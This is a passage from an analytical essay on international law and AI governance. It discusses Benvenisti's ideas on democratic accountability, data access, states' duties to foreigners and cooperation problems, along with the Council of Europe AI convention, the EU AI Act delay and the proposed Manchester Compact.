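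Persuasion experiments have the same gap, because everyone in them hears about the policy, whereas a fragmented public may never hear about it. A study of American newspapers addresses this problem more directly. James Snyder and David Strömberg reported in 2010 that local papers wrote less about a member of Congress where the papers' sales areas matched the electoral district poorly. Voters there knew less about their representative, who appeared less often before congressional committees and secured less federal money for the district. The structure of the news market was enough to weaken accountability, without anyone having to deceive voters. This supports Benvenisti's general idea, but the study concerned newspapers and cannot show that online feeds have the same effect.

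Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns all use the best models, the companies that supply those models could tilt the contest by deciding which positions they will argue for. However, the University of Oxford (2025) reported on a study of nearly 77,000 British participants in which researchers tuned very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones, so a campaign can do without the leading AI companies. It will still need a platform, a messaging service or a telephone network to reach voters, and the owners of these can refuse to carry its messages.

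### Should international law protect the democratic state?

McGregor reports that Benvenisti sees the old tools as threatened partly by the power of global technology companies, and only partly by the nature of the technology. This helps explain why he sees a task for the law of global governance, since a platform's rules on what billions of people may post and read are decisions by a private body that shape lives in many countries.

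His earlier work with George Downs suggests a further reason. They relied on national courts to restrain global bodies, and those courts need a state that respects their independence and voters who would object if it didn't. If voters can no longer judge their own government, the outside pressure that helped Kadi against the Security Council weakens too. Holding global bodies to account therefore depends on viable democratic states, so the wider task of protecting those states follows from the original one.

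European human rights law offers a starting point. According to I-CONnect's *Digital Militant Democracy*, the European Court of Human Rights closely links free elections to citizens being sufficiently informed, although it has dealt with disinformation only to a limited extent. But the European Convention binds states, so it does not directly oblige private companies to explain their ranking rules to voters.

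Giving anyone the task of protecting democracy from bad information is also risky. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, in which more than nine million people had voted. Intelligence files had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner, and the judges cited opaque use of digital technology and undeclared funding. They did not know how many votes the campaign had changed. If online persuasion is as weak as the eight-week experiment suggests, a court that acts only because voters were exposed to manipulation may damage an election more than the manipulation did.

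A court can apply a rule against undeclared funding without estimating how much anyone influenced voters. The same is true of a duty to disclose who pays for a campaign or how a feed ranks posts. Deciding that voters have been too badly misinformed to choose does require such an estimate, and the evidence for one is missing. Benvenisti's factual premises therefore support duties of disclosure well, even if the effects of persuasion are estimated to be modest, but they would have to be much stronger to justify a power to set an election aside.

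## Who should make the rules for AI: states, companies or global bodies?

A duty to disclose how a feed ranks posts needs someone to impose it. Near the end of *Upholding Democracy amid the Challenges of New Technology*, Benvenisti argues that governments can reach the internet, even though it may seem to have no location. He draws on the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manuals on cyber warfare and cyber operations. Cyberspace depends on infrastructure in states' territory, and the people who operate that infrastructure are subject to state authority, so he writes that it is not "an imaginary fifth dimension". He also quotes Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis, who observe that states control cyberspace when it suits them, "often with a heavy hand".

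AI is at least as easy to locate, because it runs in data centres that need land, electricity and permits. A government can inspect or shut down a data centre on its territory, but a government whose citizens use a chatbot that runs in another country can only block the chatbot or bargain with the company.

The phrase "when it suits them" also implies a risk, because a government that can order a platform to disclose its ranking rules may also be able to order it to hide criticism. Kikarea and Menashe cite Benvenisti for the view that domestic law cannot solve these problems alone because it differs too much between countries and may restrict freedoms too far.

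They also cite him on why companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Facebook introduced appeals and became more transparent, but the pursuit of profit has made it slower to adopt proper procedures. Governments are partly responsible, because they sometimes hand a task to a company to avoid the rules that would bind a public body. Paolo Cavaliere, in the journal issue that Kikarea and Menashe introduce, studied the European Union's code of conduct on hate speech, which encouraged platforms to police what users post. He concluded that the platforms' own policies widened the range of speech that could be restricted. Under such an arrangement, the government may blame the company for removing a user's post, while the company says it was following the code.

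### Data as a shared river

In his main proposal, as Kikarea and Menashe describe it, Benvenisti wants international law to treat large collections of aggregated, anonymised data as a resource that others have a right to access. Because millions of people in many countries contribute to these collections every day, he invokes the "common heritage of mankind". Under this legal concept, developed for resources such as the deep seabed, nobody may monopolise what belongs to everyone.

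Benvenisti takes the law of shared rivers as his model. A state upstream may use the water on its territory, but it must exchange information about the river with the states downstream and warn them before it builds a dam. In the same way, a company could keep its data and still have duties to users and states. Benvenisti argues that governments, monitoring agencies and other bodies need access to the data because otherwise they cannot hold anyone accountable for the decisions that algorithms make from it. In the earlier benefit example, an outside monitor with anonymised records could discover how many honest people had lost their payments, even if the agency had never published the number.

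Data are easier to share than water in one respect, because a company that gives someone a copy still has the original. But unlike river levels, data about people can be private, and someone who combines anonymised records with other information can often identify the people in them. The proposal would also give data to governments, some of which would use them to watch their critics. Access for independent researchers carries less of this risk, and the EU already requires the largest platforms to grant it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A regulator with a large market can therefore enforce part of Benvenisti's idea without a new treaty, but a small country could hardly do the same.

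### What governments owe to foreigners

If the strongest regulators are a few rich states and the EU, people elsewhere depend on decisions in which they have no vote. Benvenisti had worked on this problem before he wrote about algorithms. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) compares sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate separated from others by rivers or deserts, and sovereignty today to owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise shared by two hundred families, none of whom can move out.

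Benvenisti's summary for an online debate, *AJIL Symposium* (2013), gives three reasons why a government has obligations to people outside its borders. First, people cannot govern their own lives if self-determination stops at the border while decisions made abroad shape their opportunities. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself must explain why to everyone else.

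The resulting duties are modest. A government must take foreigners' interests into account, hear from those it affects before it decides, and accommodate those interests if it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. It may still favour its own citizens, but it owes these duties even to foreigners whose governments do not reciprocate.

Benvenisti does not apply this theory to AI there, but a hypothetical example shows what it would require. Suppose a company stops its chatbot from giving wrong polling dates during elections in its home country, but does not do the same in a smaller country. If extending the protection abroad costs practically nothing, the home government should make sure the company does so. If doing so requires a new team of specialists in the smaller country's language, the home government need only listen to the foreign voters, weigh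 their interests and explain its decision.

The usefulness of such an explanation depends on who can question it. Replying to critics in the same debate, Benvenisti discussed a dispute over whaling. A 1946 convention lets a government permit the killing of whales for research as it "thinks fit", and Australia argued that Japan had to prove its permits served science. If Australia was right, he wrote, Japan would have to provide better evidence and seriously consider others' views, but it would still make the final decision. He called this an "imperfect" obligation, which no court could enforce but public shaming could make effective. He left open whether an international court should review the explanation.

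In 2014 the International Court of Justice found that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan started another Antarctic research programme the next year, and in 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Because Japan had to explain its permits, the court could reject a bad reason and end one programme, but the duty to explain could not keep Japan in the Commission. Benvenisti wanted states to keep the option of leaving international bodies, to protect democratic debate at home.

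The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden objected that the theory was less modest than it looked and might harm developing countries. Benvenisti accepted the first point, since the duty also covers a failure to improve foreigners' welfare. He answered the second by citing India's Supreme Court, which had denied the drug company Novartis extended patent protection and endorsed the Indian parliament's wish to help poor people abroad obtain medicines. He also expected the theory to constrain powerful countries most. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2015) explains that he is mainly concerned with individuals who have little voice against foreign states, multinational corporations and global bodies. He argues that aid and protection from abroad still treat such people "as objects rather than as agents".

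The theory has since gained some judicial support. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in discussing fairness between generations. *Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory by rejecting a purely domestic view of what a state is responsible for, and that it also develops the theory in ways he had not foreseen. However, advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one concerned greenhouse gases, whose effects scientists can measure much better than those of a recommendation algorithm.

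### Why governments cheat

Governments that accept such duties may still fail to act together. *The WHO—Destined to Fail?* (Benvenisti, 2020) examines this problem in the World Health Organization's response to Covid-19. The WHO reacted slowly to the outbreak and advised states against travel bans even after China had locked down Wuhan. Benvenisti considers these errors less important than the organization's design. Its founders thought global health was a coordination problem, but it is also a cooperation problem.

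An example from AI, not Benvenisti's own, shows the difference. Suppose two countries want to exchange reports of AI accidents and must choose between two forms. Each gains 3 points if they choose the same form and nothing if they choose different ones. In this coordination problem, neither country gains by switching once they agree, so nobody has to enforce the agreement.

Now suppose that each country must decide whether to make its companies test new models for three months before release. If both require tests, each gains 3 points, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one requires them, its companies lose business and it gains nothing, while the other gains 4. Whatever the other country does, each is 1 point better off without tests. Both therefore skip them and gain 1 point instead of 3, although both know what they ought to do. This is a cooperation problem, and solving it requires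 monitoring and enforcement.

Benvenisti identifies three conditions that make cooperation easier: the states face a single issue, they deal with each other often, and they are equally vulnerable. Pandemics meet none of these. They affect trade and travel as well as medicine, and they are rare (he cites an American estimate of a 4% chance of pandemic influenza each year). Some countries are also far more exposed than others. A state has a reason to conceal an outbreak, because reporting it may lead to trade barriers. AI looks slightly closer to meeting the second condition, because companies release new models several times a year and governments have frequent occasions to reward or punish each other. But AI affects almost every area of policy, and the countries that host the leading companies gain much more from them than other countries do.

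A body that manages such a problem needs impartial regulators, its own sources of information, rules for sharing the burden and means of enforcement. The WHO briefly acted as if it had some of these. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, it warned travellers against visiting Toronto, then withdrew the warning six days later after Canada protested at the highest level. When member states revised the health regulations in 2005, they required the WHO to consult a government and ask it to confirm outside reports of an outbreak in its territory before acting on them.

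The history supports Benvenisti's diagnosis but makes his remedy harder to achieve, because the governments that would have to grant a global AI regulator intrusive powers have reasons to refuse. A regulator with those powers would also revive the problem that gave rise to the law of global governance. The Security Council's sanctions committee had extensive power over Youssef Nada, who could not hold it accountable.

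### Joint rules or a different kind of law

One way to avoid this difficulty is to place common duties on states without creating a powerful global body. Frost (2024) proposes this for recommendation algorithms in *Going "Global" on Big Tech Regulation*. The article grew out of her doctoral work at Cambridge, and she thanks Benvenisti for comments. She argues that these algorithms damage people's "political voice", meaning their ability to get meaningful information and take an effective part in public debate. She regards this as a shared problem that no democracy can solve alone, because the same platforms serve many democracies and people need to discuss events beyond their borders.

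She rejects self-regulation by companies, rules set by a single dominant power, and a division of the internet into national networks. Instead she borrows the duty of due diligence from environmental law. Under this duty, a state breaks the law when it fails to take reasonable care to prevent harm across its borders, not whenever such harm occurs. Democracies could agree on what reasonable care means for recommendation algorithms, and each could then apply the standard through its own laws and courts.

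This plan would require less of governments than granting the powers the WHO lacked, so they are more likely to adopt it. But researchers have hardly begun to measure how much a social media feed fragments public debate, whereas a factory's neighbours can measure the pollution in a river. Without such a measure, a government can always say that it took enough care. The plan also depends heavily on the United States, which is home to most of the largest platforms and profits from them.

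Kikarea and Menashe suggest starting with a treaty of general principles and adding specific obligations later, as states did for the ozone layer in 1985 and 1987. This worked very well for ozone, but global emissions continued to rise after states began using the same method for climate change in 1992, so the method does not remove the incentive to cheat.

Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, thinks international lawyers focus on the wrong actors. Treaties put obligations on states, but a handful of corporations hold much of the power over AI, and some have more resources than the countries in which they operate. A company may have its data labelled in one country, test its algorithm in a second and sell the product in many others. A government in a poorer country may be unable to understand what a system does to its citizens, let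 alone correct it. OpenAI's use of outsourced content moderators in Kenya illustrates how hard it is to enforce rights there.

Figueroa also argues that ordinary domestic law helps the companies. Contract law enforces their terms of service and confidentiality agreements, intellectual property law protects their secrets, and tort law limits their liability. Data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals, although the harm often falls on groups. A treaty that proclaims transparency but leaves these laws in place will change little.

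This argument is strong against treaties that contain only principles but weaker against international law in general, which Figueroa accepts will be part of the solution. Governments made the domestic rules he lists and can change them. They changed such rules by treaty in 1994, when the agreement on intellectual property required countries around the world to protect patents. Drug companies wanted that treaty, but nobody with comparable influence is pressing for one that would weaken trade secrets in AI. The obstacle therefore seems more political than conceptual, which is close to Figueroa's own point about power.

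In *Re-Constituting Global Cyber Law*, Streinz (2018) responds to the complaint about categories by proposing a body of principles and practices for everyone who has power over the internet, public or private, whether they write laws or code. But he does not claim that this law would rank above national law, so a company that ignored it would still have to be sued or fined under some country's rules.

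### What the current rules give an affected person

Suppose the honest claimant who lost her benefits because of an 8% score lives in Europe and wants to hold someone accountable. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members, and it binds only those that ratify it. A state that ratifies must make sure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects have enough information to contest its decisions and can complain to a competent authority. If her country ratified, the claimant could demand an explanation from the agency, but national law would determine what happened if the explanation was inadequate. Governments must report on their compliance to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine them.

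The convention lets states choose how to address the risks from private companies that do not act for a public authority. It also lets them exclude activities related to national security, so a state could treat a case like Eyal Weizman's as outside the convention's scope. Figueroa complains that the convention's 36 articles restate accepted principles and introduce no innovative mechanisms.

Broad principles can still be effective if a court applies them. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the Dutch law behind SyRI, a system that searched government records for likely benefit fraud, because it found the system too opaque to verify. Civil society groups had brought the case under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950 and doesn't mention computers. Benvenisti and Downs relied on national courts like this one, but claimants need a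 country whose judges are independent and willing to apply treaties.

The EU's AI Act sets more specific duties and heavier penalties. Systems that decide on public benefits or assess the risk from travellers at a border count as high-risk. A public body will have to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and notify a regulator. This comes close to McGregor's demand that accountability begin with the decision to adopt a system, although the agency need not consult the claimants. They will be able to ask the agency to explain the system's role in the decision. Companies that break their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies.

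She will have to wait for most of this. The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems like the agency's. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply properly before technical standards were ready. That is a reasonable concern, but in the meantime the claimant has to rely on older law, such as the EU's data protection rules.

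The delay also affects foreigners. In his 2013 reply, Benvenisti asked, without answering, "what does the EU owe to non-Europeans?" A traveller whom a computer flags at the border may have as much at stake as the claimant, but cannot vote in European elections. Under the trusteeship theory, which Benvenisti does not apply here, European lawmakers should at least have considered such travellers before postponing the rules.

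Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is at a much earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for it on 30 November 2026, and Britain will pursue it as chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It does not yet give anyone a right to demand anything. The G20 has no court and its declarations are not legally binding, so even a successful compact might let governments question one another with no sanction beyond embarrassment. The advantage of using the G20 is that the United States and China are both members.

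The distinction between coordination and cooperation suggests which parts of the compact would be hard to achieve. Governments could probably agree on what counts as an AI incident. Reporting their own incidents is harder, because a country that admits a serious failure may lose investors, much as one that reports an outbreak may lose trade. Independent checks could help if the inspectors do not rely for information on the government or company they inspect.

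Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*), although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. Waiting for international agreement makes sense for a rule such as a compulsory delay before release, because a country that acts alone may lose business to its rivals. There is less reason to wait before requiring British agencies to tell a benefit claimant why a computer flagged her, since Britain could impose that duty on its own.
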